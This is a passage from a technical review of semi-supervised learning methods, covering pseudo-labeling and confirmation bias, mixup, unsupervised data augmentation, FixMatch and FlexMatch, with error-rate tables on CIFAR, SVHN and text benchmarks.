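The mistake also gets harder to undo. If someone supplied the label "dog" at the start, one step of size 1 would lower the probability of "cat" to 0.45 and correct the classification. Once that probability has reached 0.80, the correction takes two steps, and at 0.90 it takes three. In practice nobody supplies that label. Because the model uses the same weights for every image, a step that raises the "cat" score of one dog will usually raise it for similar dogs too, and some of those may cross 0.50 and get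 the wrong pseudo-label.

When the soft target equals the current prediction, $q-p=0$, so the logit doesn't change and the mistake neither grows nor shrinks. This holds only when the target and the prediction come from the same weights and the same input. A consistency loss gets its gradient by changing the weights or the input between the two, for example by shifting the image.

The same arithmetic shows that Lee's equivalence between pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization is loose. Both losses push an uncertain prediction toward certainty, but at $p=0.60$ a step on the hard label adds 0.40 to the logit $z$, while a step on the entropy adds $z\,p(1-p)$, which is only 0.10. Above a probability of about 0.78, the entropy step is larger. The hard-label step is largest for the predictions the network is least sure of, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.

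Pseudo-labels can work despite these problems, partly because networks tend to learn patterns that hold across many images before they memorize exceptions. In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained with different step sizes. With small steps, test accuracy rose early and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. With steps ten times as large, it stayed high. If most pseudo-labels in a group of similar images are correct, a network that hasn't yet memorized the exceptions can classify the mislabeled images correctly too, which improves the next round of pseudo-labels. But if most of the labels are wrong, the same tendency spreads the mistake to the rest of the group.

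Researchers on other tasks described the same problem under other names. *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (2024) calls it semantic drift, a term used in work on self-training since at least 2007. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) describes noise accumulating in a positive feedback loop when a model labels the same images it has just trained on. To counter this, the method splits the unlabeled images in two, trains on one half and labels the other, then swaps the halves in the next round. It also resets the network to random weights before every round, which removes the network's old confidence but leaves the labels it has already passed on unchanged.

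### Soft labels and two extra terms

By 2018, pseudo-labels looked like a weak alternative to consistency losses. Oliver and colleagues ran a standardized comparison on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. A version that used only confident pseudo-labels had an error of 17.78%, higher than that of every consistency method they tested.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, suspected that confirmation bias was limiting pseudo-labeling and tried to remove it. They started from Tanaka and colleagues' method for correcting wrong labels in a fully labeled dataset, and applied it only to unlabeled images.

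The network first trains for 10 epochs on the labeled images. Each unlabeled image then has a soft pseudo-label, the full list of probabilities the network gave it during the previous epoch. The network trains on all the images, and its new predictions replace the old pseudo-labels at the end of each epoch. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.55 in the last epoch and gives it 0.60 now, the target of 0.55 pulls the prediction back a little, whereas a hard label would push it up.

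Two extra terms go into the loss:

$$\ell=\ell^*+\lambda_A\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{\bar h_c}+\lambda_H\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}f_\theta(x_i)_c\ln f_\theta(x_i)_c\Big)$$

Here $\ell^*$ is the cross-entropy on true labels and pseudo-labels together, $p_c$ is the share of images that should belong to class $c$, and $\bar h_c$ is the average probability the network gives to class $c$ over a batch of $N$ images. Arazo and colleagues used $\lambda_A=0.8$ and $\lambda_H=0.4$, the same values Tanaka's group had used.

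The term with $\lambda_A$ is a class-balance term that penalizes the constant answer. Tanaka and colleagues needed it because their method replaces all the labels, leaving no fixed ones to rule that answer out. With two equally common classes, the term is 0 when the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), 0.22 at (0.8, 0.2) and 1.61 at (0.99, 0.01), and it grows without limit as the average approaches (1, 0). It does not penalize swapping the cat and dog labels, and it requires knowing the class proportions in advance. This is easy for CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. Tanaka's group noted that estimating the average from a single batch breaks down when there are many classes or when some are very rare.

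The $\lambda_H$ term is entropy minimization again. Soft labels need it because a target equal to the prediction gives no gradient, and Tanaka and colleagues found that learning stalled without it. It brings back a little of the self-reinforcement that soft labels had removed. In the two-class example, with $\lambda_H=0.4$, one step moves the wrong prediction from 0.60 to 0.61, rather than to 0.69.

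Even with these changes, the method still fitted its own errors on CIFAR-10, and Arazo and colleagues called it "naive" pseudo-labeling. On the two interlocking crescents, with four labels per class, its decision boundary was a straight line that cut through both.

### Mixup

Their main remedy was *mixup*, a technique that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, had introduced for supervised training. Mixup trains on blends of two random examples instead of on the examples themselves:

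$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q$$

The number $\delta$ is random and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one image has the pseudo-label (0.95, 0.05) and another has (0.10, 0.90), where the first number is the probability of "cat". With $\delta=0.6$, the network's input is 60% the first image and 40% the second, and its target is (0.61, 0.39). A network that gives extreme probabilities to everything will do badly on such blends, so mixup discourages overconfidence. It also makes individual labels harder to memorize, because an image rarely appears twice in the same blend.

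Zhang and colleagues had shown how strong this second effect can be. They replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random noise and trained for 200 epochs. The ordinary network's test error rose from a low of 18.8% to 44.6% by the end of training, when it reproduced more than 99% of the corrupted labels. With mixup, the final test error was 12.7%, and the network's predictions differed from the corrupted labels 86% of the time.

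That result does not settle the matter for pseudo-labels. Random label errors partly cancel out, but a network's own errors follow a pattern, such as labeling one breed of dog as a cat. Resistance to memorizing isolated errors helps less against these consistent errors.

Mixup also requires a second pass over the unmixed images to produce the pseudo-labels, because the network's output on a blend of two images can't serve as the pseudo-label for either one. Arazo and colleagues switched off dropout and augmentation in this pass, and found that omitting augmentation consistently improved the results.

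### True labels in every batch

With 500 labels among roughly 45,000 training images, a random batch of 100 contains about one labeled image. The other 99 train the network on its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum of two averages, weighted by the number of labeled and unlabeled images, and pointed out that this gives fitting pseudo-labels far more weight than fitting true labels.

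They therefore put at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100, so each labeled image appeared about 17 times as often as an unlabeled one. Giving the labeled images a larger weight would also have changed the balance, but they preferred repetition because it corrects the network at every step instead of making occasional large corrections.

Requiring too many labeled images in each batch can raise the error. With mixup and 500 labels, the validation error was 13.14% with a minimum of 8 labeled images per batch, 13.68% with 16, 14.58% with 32 and 19.40% with 64. At 64, most of each batch comes from the same 500 images, so the network trains on less of the unlabeled data.

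### What the remedies achieved

The table gives validation error rates for the network with 13 layers that most earlier papers had used.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

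With 500 labels, naive pseudo-labeling probably did more harm than good. The same network trained only on the 500 labeled images had a test error of 43.64%, though the comparison is rough because that run also used dropout and stronger augmentation. With 4,000 labels, naive pseudo-labeling clearly helped, since training on the labeled images alone gave an error of 19.26%.

The number of true labels in each batch may matter more than the number per class. CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels has only 40 labeled images per class, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, yet naive pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 did no worse than training on the labels alone, which gave an error of 54.49%. With 4,000 labels, each batch contains about nine true labels, whatever the number of classes. The table is consistent with this explanation, because a minimum of 16 labeled images per batch cut the error by 17 points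 where batches had contained one label and by only 0.5 to 2 points where they had contained nine.

With 500 labels, neither mixup nor a minimum number of labeled examples per batch was enough alone, but the two together did far better than either. Mixup slows the fitting of wrong pseudo-labels, and the labeled examples provide correct labels to fit in the meantime. Arazo and colleagues reported one figure for each setting, without a spread, but differences of 17 points or more are unlikely to be noise.

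### Measuring certainty on wrong predictions

An error rate can't show whether the network is becoming surer of its mistakes, so Arazo and colleagues measured that separately. In each epoch $t$ they collected the $M_t$ images that the network got wrong and computed

$$r_t=-\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln f_\theta(x_m)_c$$

This is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and it rises as the prediction moves away from uniform. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.10 for every class gives 2.30. If one class gets 0.60 and the others split the rest evenly, the value is 2.85, and if that class gets 0.99, it is 6.12.

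Without the remedies, $r_t$ rose sharply during training, as expected from the self-reinforcement argument. Mixup lowered it with both 500 and 4,000 labels, and the labeled minimum lowered it further with 500 labels.

The measure has weaknesses as a warning signal. With 500 labels, adding the minimum to mixup reduced $r_t$ only slightly, yet it cut the error from 32.10% to 13.68%. A network's certainty about its mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how many it makes. Computing $r_t$ also requires the true labels, which someone with unlabeled images would not have.

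### Failures that remained

The extra terms could also raise the error when their weights were out of balance. With 500 labels, mixup and the labeled minimum in place, Arazo and colleagues lowered the class-balance weight to 0.1 and raised the entropy weight in steps from 0.1 to 2. The error rose from 22.94% to 29.64%, 60.76% and finally 83.96%, close to the 90% that would result from giving all images the same class. The entropy term, which favors confident predictions, had evidently outweighed the class-balance term, which favors using all the classes. With the entropy weight still at 2, raising the class-balance weight to 2 reduced the error to 23.40%. Even with 4,000 labels, the worst combination gave an error of 33.98%, against 6.90% for the usual setting.

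Changing the network mattered almost as much. With both remedies and 500 labels, the 13-layer network had an error of 13.68% and a larger residual network had 13.90%, but the small Wide ResNet from Oliver's comparison had 29.50%. It was fitting wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labeled images. Dropout that switched off 10% of its units cut the error to 14.14%, but at 30% the error was 30.56%. Light dropout combined with random color changes brought it down to 10.94%. With 4,000 labels, all three networks had errors between 5.94% and 6.90% before any of these additions, so the choice of network mattered only when labels were scarce.

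With 250 labels, the additions were no longer enough for two of the three networks. The 13-layer network, which has 3 million weights, still reached a test error of 9.37%. The error was 24.81% for the Wide ResNet (1.5 million weights) and 23.86% for the larger residual network (11 million), both with a spread of about five points between runs. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which networks fail.

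### Pseudo-labels against consistency losses

For the final comparison, Arazo and colleagues combined mixup, the labeled minimum, dropout and color changes. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 for the 13-layer network. Interpolation consistency training is a consistency method that also uses mixup. It trains the network so that its prediction on a blend of two unlabeled images matches the same blend of its predictions on the two images.

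| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.64% | 34.83% | 19.26% |
| Mean teacher | 27.45% | 19.04% | 11.41% |
| Interpolation consistency training | not reported | 15.48% | 7.29% |
| Arazo and colleagues | 8.80% | 6.85% | 5.97% |

In Oliver's tests the year before, pseudo-labels had performed worse than every consistency method. Now they performed better than every consistency method that Arazo and colleagues listed for this network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pseudo-labeling had done poorly because the network was fitting its own errors unchecked, not because it used predictions as labels.

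The margin over the mean teacher overstates the advantage of pseudo-labels themselves. Interpolation consistency training, which also uses mixup, was only 1.3 points behind with 4,000 labels, and most of the consistency results came from earlier papers that had used weaker augmentation. Arazo and colleagues also reported the best epoch after returning their validation images to the training set, which biases their error rates downward if they chose that epoch using the test images. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, a combination of the mean teacher with another method's pseudo-labels had a slightly lower error, at 3.35% against 3.55%. On the Wide ResNet with 500 labels, MixMatch, a 2019 method that combines consistency with mixup, had an error of 9.65%, compared with 14.25% for pseudo-labels.

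The claim to have avoided consistency regularization also depends partly on how the term is defined. The network produces a pseudo-label from an unaltered image, without dropout, in one epoch. In the next epoch, it is trained to match that label on a shifted, recolored and blended copy, with dropout switched on. This is close to temporal ensembling that uses only the previous epoch's predictions as targets. By 2019, the two families of methods differed less in their training objectives than in how they kept the network from reinforcing its own mistakes.

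### How much the start decides

If training on wrong pseudo-labels leads a model to produce more of them, the accuracy of the first pseudo-labels should have a lasting effect. For SVHN, Arazo and colleagues therefore trained on labeled data alone for 150 epochs before using any pseudo-labels, so that the model would start with good predictions and converge reliably.

In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested the timing by training a small network on the two crescents with FlexMatch, a later method that learns from confident pseudo-labels. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but clearly worse with 2. Most of the improvement happened in the first 25 of 200 training iterations, and after that the network corrected few of its remaining errors.

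They then helped the network for five epochs at a time by grouping the points into clusters, spreading the few labels within each cluster, and adding the result to the network's own pseudo-labels. They did this at the start of training in some runs, and a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through in others. Over 20 runs, average accuracy was higher the earlier the help came, although the information was the same each time.

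On CIFAR-10 with only 10 labels, one per class on average, similar early help raised FlexMatch's accuracy from 58.17% to 68.01%. The spread was 13 to 16 points over three runs, so this is weak evidence by itself. Choosing typical images as the 10 to label had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 76.65%, and adding the early help raised it further to 82.95%. With 40 labels, the full method was no better than plain FlexMatch, at 94.35% against 94.86%.

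So it is hard for a network to recover from a bad start when labels are very scarce, but a few dozen labels can be enough to remove the problem on an easy dataset. The early help also had to stop before training ended. Keeping it throughout limited accuracy, because the network's own predictions had become more accurate than the labels meant to guide them.

*Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* assumes the opposite, that later pseudo-labels are noisier than earlier ones. The two accounts concern different procedures. FlexMatch recalculates its pseudo-labels throughout training, so they can improve along with the network. Classic self-training adds new labels to a growing pool in rounds, so errors from one round carry over to the next. In both procedures, the quality of the labels depends on the quality of the model that produced them.

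### Lessons to carry forward

The experiments suggest four precautions for any model that trains on its own outputs. They can be checked one by one against language models.

1. **Start accurate.** The model should already be right most of the time, on each kind of input, before its outputs become targets. A high average is not enough if it hides a group of similar inputs on which the model is mostly wrong.
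2. **Keep true labels in every batch.** Their share of each training step seems to matter as well as their total number. This precaution has the clearest support from Arazo's experiments, and it is the one that label-free training gives up.
3. **Avoid overconfident targets.** Soft labels and mixup do this by weakening the push toward certainty. Confidence thresholds take another route and leave uncertain examples out, which does nothing about a mistake the model is already sure of.
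4. **Keep the answers from collapsing to one class.** A class-balance term works when someone knows roughly how often each answer should occur. For open-ended questions nobody has such a list, and a language model that learns from its own majority votes can make its votes unanimous without making them correct.

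## Stronger augmentation and confidence thresholds, 2019–2022

Before 2019, most consistency methods altered images only slightly, by shifting them a few pixels, mirroring them or adding a little noise. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used much heavier alterations and applied the method to text as well as images. A year later, FixMatch combined heavy alterations with hard pseudo-labels and a strict confidence threshold.

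### Unsupervised data augmentation

Unsupervised data augmentation, or UDA, minimizes this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_L}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y|x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_U}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim q(\hat x|x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|\hat x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q(\hat x|x)$ is the random procedure that turns an example $x$ into an altered copy $\hat x$, and $\tilde\theta$ is a fixed copy of the current weights. The teacher and the student have the same weights, but the teacher processes the original example and the student the altered one. With the stop-gradient, training changes only the student's prediction, which is probably the less accurate of the two. For images, the teacher's version also has small random crops and flips, to match the labeled training images. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in most experiments.

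The alterations for images come from RandAugment, which randomly picks two operations and their strengths. The list of 15 operations includes rotating the image, inverting its colors and blanking out a patch. An earlier method, AutoAugment, searched for the best combinations using labeled images, which is impractical when labels are scarce.

For text, Xie and colleagues used *back-translation*. They machine-translated an English review into French and back, choosing words partly at random so that the same review could produce several paraphrases. In one example, "this movie is very good" came back as "the film was cheerful". The temperature setting controls how often the system picks less probable words. At 0, all the paraphrases of a sentence were identical, and at 1, they were barely readable. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best, and variety mattered more than the quality of each paraphrase.

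Back-translation can lose the words that reveal a text's topic. For DBpedia, a dataset of short texts sorted by topic, "Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training" instead replaced uninformative words with other uninformative words and usually kept the keywords.

### How much the alteration matters

Xie and colleagues compared alterations on CIFAR-10 and on Yelp-5, a set of reviews rated from one to five stars. The table gives error rates from the final 2020 version of their paper. For CIFAR-10, "all labels" means 50,000 and "few labels" means 4,000. For Yelp-5, the numbers are 650,000 and 2,500.

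| Data and alteration | All labels | Few labels plus unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crops and flips | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| CIFAR-10, blanking out a patch (Cutout) | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| CIFAR-10, RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |
| Yelp-5, none | 38.36% | 50.80% |
| Yelp-5, random word swaps | 37.24% | 43.38% |
| Yelp-5, back-translation | 36.71% | 41.35% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing crops and flips with RandAugment lowered the error rate by 1.1 percentage points when all the images had labels, and by 6.6 points when only 4,000 did. The augmentations ranked in the same order in both cases, so one that works well in supervised training may also be a good choice for consistency training. This is weak evidence for a general rule, however, because it comes from only two datasets with three settings each.

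Xie and colleagues explained the advantage with a graph. Every possible example is a point, and a line joins two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the correct class, each connected group of points belongs to a single class, and one label is enough for the whole group. With $k$ equally common groups and $m$ randomly chosen labels, the probability that a new example belongs to a group without a label is $(1-1/k)^m$. With 40 labels, this is 1.5% for 10 groups and 67% for 100. Stronger alterations connect more points and leave fewer groups. The calculation assumes that labels spread through a group without error, so it does not account for confirmation bias.

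### Masking, sharpening and gradual release

UDA applies its consistency loss only to unlabeled examples on which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, a technique called *confidence masking*. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and at 0.5 for ImageNet.

They then *sharpen* the target by dividing the teacher's logits by 0.4 before computing the probabilities. With two classes, this turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.73, 0.27) and (0.9, 0.1) into (0.996, 0.004). Sharpening therefore brings back some of the push toward certainty that a hard pseudo-label gives, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

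The 2019 version of the paper also describes *training signal annealing*, which releases the labeled loss gradually. With few labels, a network can memorize them long before it has learned much from the unlabeled data. At step $t$ of $T$, the method drops a labeled example from the loss if the network already gives the correct class a probability above

$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{K}+\alpha_t\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

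where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha_t$ rises toward 1 during training. In the slowest schedule, $\alpha_t=e^{5(t/T-1)}$. With five classes, the cut-off is then 0.27 halfway through training and reaches 1 only at the end. A linear schedule gives 0.60 at the halfway point.

On Yelp-5, with 2,500 labeled reviews and 6 million unlabeled ones, the error was 50.81% without annealing, 45.41% with the linear schedule and 41.35% with the slowest schedule. A network trained on the labeled reviews alone had an error of 50.80%, so in this comparison the unlabeled reviews did not help without annealing. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and 50,000 unlabeled images, the linear schedule lowered the error only from 5.67% to 5.29%, and the slowest schedule raised it to 7.81%.

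This is nearly the reverse of what Arazo and colleagues did when they showed the network its labeled images more often. Early in the slow schedule, annealing can remove a labeled example that the network gets wrong, for instance when it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct rating and 0.30 to another. Annealing may help only when labels are so few that the network would otherwise memorize them almost immediately.

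### Text classification with BERT

The text experiments are an early link between consistency regularization and language models. Xie and colleagues started some of their networks from BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. Their six tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative (IMDb, Yelp-2 and Amazon-2), predict a review's star rating (Yelp-5 and Amazon-5), and identify a text's topic (DBpedia).

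In the table, arrows run from the error rate without UDA to the rate with it. "BERT, adapted" is the large model after further training to predict hidden words in unlabeled text from the task. The last row gives the large model's error rate when trained on all the labels.

| Starting point | IMDb, 20 labels | Yelp-2, 20 | Amazon-2, 20 | Yelp-5, 2,500 | Amazon-5, 2,500 | DBpedia, 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
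| Random weights | 43.27 → 25.23 | 40.25 → 8.33 | 45.39 → 16.16 | 50.80 → 41.35 | 55.70 → 44.19 | 41.14 → 7.24 |
| BERT, base | 18.40 → 5.45 | 13.60 → 2.61 | 26.75 → 3.96 | 41.00 → 33.80 | 44.09 → 38.40 | 2.58 → 1.33 |
| BERT, large | 11.72 → 4.78 | 10.55 → 2.50 | 15.54 → 3.93 | 38.90 → 33.54 | 42.30 → 37.80 | 1.68 → 1.09 |
| BERT, adapted | 6.50 → 4.20 | 2.94 → 2.05 | 12.17 → 3.50 | 32.39 → 32.08 | 37.32 → 37.12 | not run |
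| BERT, large, all labels | 4.51 | 1.89 | 2.63 | 29.32 | 34.17 | 0.64 |

The best-known result is an error rate of 4.20% on IMDb with 20 labeled reviews. The best model from before BERT had an error rate of 4.32% after training on 25,000 labeled reviews. But most of the improvement came from pre-training. With the same 20 labels and no consistency loss, the error rate was 43.27% starting from random weights and 6.50% starting from the adapted BERT.

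UDA generally helped less when the starting model was better. On IMDb, it lowered error by 18 points starting from random weights, 13 from the base model, 7 from the large one and 2.3 from the adapted one. On the two star-rating tasks, it lowered the adapted model's error by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. The adapted model had already learned from unlabeled reviews in another way, which left less for the consistency loss to add. Amazon-2 was an exception, where UDA lowered even the adapted model's error by almost 9 points.

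BERT was an ordinary classifier here, with at most 14 possible answers, and the objective still included the labeled loss. Later consistency training of language models usually has neither a small, fixed set of answers nor a labeled loss.

### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified this approach. The network makes a prediction $q_b$ on a weakly altered copy $\alpha(u_b)$ of each unlabeled image. If its highest probability is at least $\tau$, the most probable class $\hat q_b$ becomes a hard pseudo-label for a strongly altered copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$. The loss for a batch is

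$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}-\ln p_\theta\big(y_b|\alpha(x_b)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbb{1}\big[\max q_b\ge\tau\big]\Big(-\ln p_\theta\big(\hat q_b|\mathcal{A}(u_b)\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the small-image datasets, Sohn and colleagues used $\tau=0.95$, $\lambda=1$, $B=64$ and $\mu=7$, so each batch had 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images. The weak alterations were flips and shifts of up to an eighth of the image. The strong ones were RandAugment or a similar method, followed by Cutout.

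Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 on a weakly altered photograph. This passes the threshold, so the pseudo-label is "dog". If the network gives "dog" only 0.40 on the strongly altered copy, the loss is $-\ln 0.40\approx 0.92$, and training raises that probability. If the network gives "dog" 0.80 on the weak copy of another photograph, this fails the threshold, and the photograph adds nothing to the loss at this step, whatever the network predicts on the strong copy. It can pass later if the network becomes more confident.

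The threshold selects labels that are likely to be correct, and the strong alteration lets the network learn more from them, as the first photograph also shows. Ordinary pseudo-labeling would train the network on the same copy that produced the label. With two classes, a gradient step of size 1 would then change the logit by $1-0.97=0.03$, so the network would learn almost nothing from a confident label. On the strong copy, the same step changes the logit by $1-0.40=0.60$, or 20 times as much.

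Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training. The loss is averaged over all unlabeled images, including those below the threshold, so the unlabeled term starts small and grows as more predictions reach it. Sohn and colleagues found that they did not need to raise $\lambda$ gradually, which earlier methods had done.

The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates for FixMatch and the older methods, all run in the same codebase. The methods in the first and last rows use RandAugment.

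| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, strong alterations | 64.01% | 39.12% | 12.74% |
| Pi-model | not run | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Pseudo-labels | not run | 49.78% | 16.09% |
| Mean teacher | not run | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| MixMatch | 47.54% | 11.05% | 6.42% |
| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch | 13.81% | 5.07% | 4.26% |

MixMatch (2019) averages the network's predictions on several weakly altered copies of an image, sharpens the average and uses it as the target. It also blends images and targets with mixup. It does not use strong alterations or a threshold. With 40 labels, its error varied by more than 11 points depending on which images were labeled.

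Noisy Student, published in 2020, adds strong augmentation to classic self-training. A teacher model trained on ImageNet assigns labels to a much larger collection of images, and a new student model learns those labels from augmented copies. The student then becomes the next teacher. Sohn and colleagues call its ImageNet results impressive, but the method relied on a full set of labels and a huge unlabeled collection.

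The network in the first row of the table, trained with strong alterations on only the labeled images, had a lower error with either 250 or 4,000 labels than the Pi-model or pseudo-labels, which used weak alterations and all the unlabeled images. Part of FixMatch's lead over the older methods therefore comes from better alterations, which would have helped supervised training too. Its lead over the labels-only network, with an error of 5.07% against 39.12% at 250 labels, comes from the unlabeled images.

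FixMatch was also sensitive to random seeds, the choice of labeled images, and training settings. On a single set of 40 labeled images, five runs with different random seeds had error rates from 5.46% to 13.32%. With one label per class, accuracy was about 78% when the ten labeled images were typical of their classes and 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers. A bad choice of weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

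### Strong alterations or the threshold?

Sohn and colleagues changed parts of FixMatch one at a time on a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, where the full method had an error rate of 4.84%. When they trained the student on weakly augmented images, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, even though every batch still included labeled images. When both the teacher's and the student's images were strongly augmented, training diverged early. When the teacher's images were not augmented at all, the network overfitted its own pseudo-labels.

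Lowering the threshold did much less damage. The table gives the state of the network at the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error | Unlabeled images that passed | Wrong pseudo-labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100% | 6.39% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.82% | 5.35% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.13% | 3.47% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 96.35% | 2.30% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.14% | 2.06% |

With a threshold of 0.25, which excluded nothing by the end of training, the error rose by only 1.6 points. So on this dataset, the difference between the teacher's and the student's images kept the error down far more than the threshold did.

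### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold filters out a wrong pseudo-label only if the network gives it a low probability. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on a photograph of a dog, FixMatch accepts the pseudo-label and trains the network to make the same mistake on heavily altered copies of the photograph.

The last table gives an idea of how common this is. At a threshold of 0.95, the accepted mistakes were 3.4% of all the unlabeled images. If the network was wrong about as often on those images as on the test images, about 70% of its mistakes passed the threshold. At 0.99, the same calculation gives 38%, yet the test error was slightly higher, perhaps because the stricter threshold also excluded useful images. Differences of 0.2 points on one set of labels may be noise, but raising the threshold didn't bring another large improvement.

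The filter is also least effective when confirmation bias is strongest, because the network becomes more confident in its mistakes and they pass the threshold. Any filter that relies on a model's own confidence has this weakness, including filters on the majority votes of language models.

### Easy classes pass first

Suppose ships and cats are equally common in the unlabeled data, but 90% of the ships pass the threshold and only 30% of the cats do. The network then trains on three times as many ships as cats. Some cats may also pass the threshold mislabeled as dogs, which makes "dog" more common among the pseudo-labels. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) treats this imbalance as a natural property of pseudo-labels that can arise even when the true classes are balanced.

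Sohn and colleagues tested a remedy called distribution alignment. It multiplies the predicted probability of each class by that class's share of the labeled data, divides by its average share of the predictions, and rescales the results to sum to one. If "dog" makes up 10% of the labels but 20% of the predictions, this halves its probability before rescaling. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, distribution alignment lowered FixMatch's error from 49.95% to 40.14%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without it.

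Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, changed the threshold instead. They count the unlabeled images $\sigma(c)$ that the network has assigned to class $c$ with a probability above 0.95, and take a low count as a sign that the class is hard or poorly learned. The class then gets a lower threshold:

$$\beta(c)=\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma(c')},\qquad \tau(c)=0.95\,\frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}$$

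Suppose that nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes have 4,800 confidently classified images each and "cat" has 2,400. Then $\beta$ is 0.5 for "cat", and its threshold falls to 0.32, while the others stay at 0.95. The network now also trains on images that it classifies as "cat" with confidence between 0.32 and 0.95, which include many cats and some other animals.

Early in training, a network's random initial weights may lead it to assign most images to a single class, which makes the counts unreliable. So while most images are still below 0.95 confidence, FlexMatch divides by the number of those images instead of the largest count. All the thresholds start near zero and rise together.

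The table compares error rates from the FlexMatch paper. On some of these tasks, that paper's code gave lower errors for FixMatch than Sohn and colleagues had reported. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Data and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20% | 21.90% |
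| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

FlexMatch helped most with few labels and hard classes, and on CIFAR-100 it matched FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time. The reported error rates are the best from any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because picking that point requires test labels.

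On SVHN, FlexMatch did much worse. Its counts measure difficulty only if all classes are about equally common, and SVHN has far more of some digits than of others. A rare digit gets a low count even if the network recognizes it perfectly, and the resulting low threshold lets in images with uncertain predictions. That probably explains at least part of the poor result. The counts also include wrong predictions, so a class can appear well learned because the network mistakes many images of similar classes for it.

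Chen and colleagues proposed debiased self-training in 2022. According to *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025), they found that aggressive training on pseudo-labels increased a network's bias toward certain classes. They therefore gave the network two output layers. The main layer produces the pseudo-labels, and only the second layer trains on them, so a wrong pseudo-label cannot directly change the layer that produced it. Pseudo-labels can still affect the main layer indirectly if the two layers share the rest of the network, because training on them changes the features that the main layer uses. Tarvainen and Valpola had used a similar design in 2017 to separate the labeled and consistency losses.

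### Starting from a large pretrained model

The scores above are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the networks started from random weights. By 2025, someone with few labels would normally start from a model already trained on millions of images. *Unlabeled Data vs. Pre-trained Knowledge* (2025) compared FixMatch and related methods with pretrained models that link images to text, tuned on the same labeled images but no unlabeled ones. The pretrained models were more accurate. On ImageNet, FixMatch was still behind with about 10% of the labels. On the CIFAR datasets, the older methods took several hours to train, while tuning a pretrained model took minutes.

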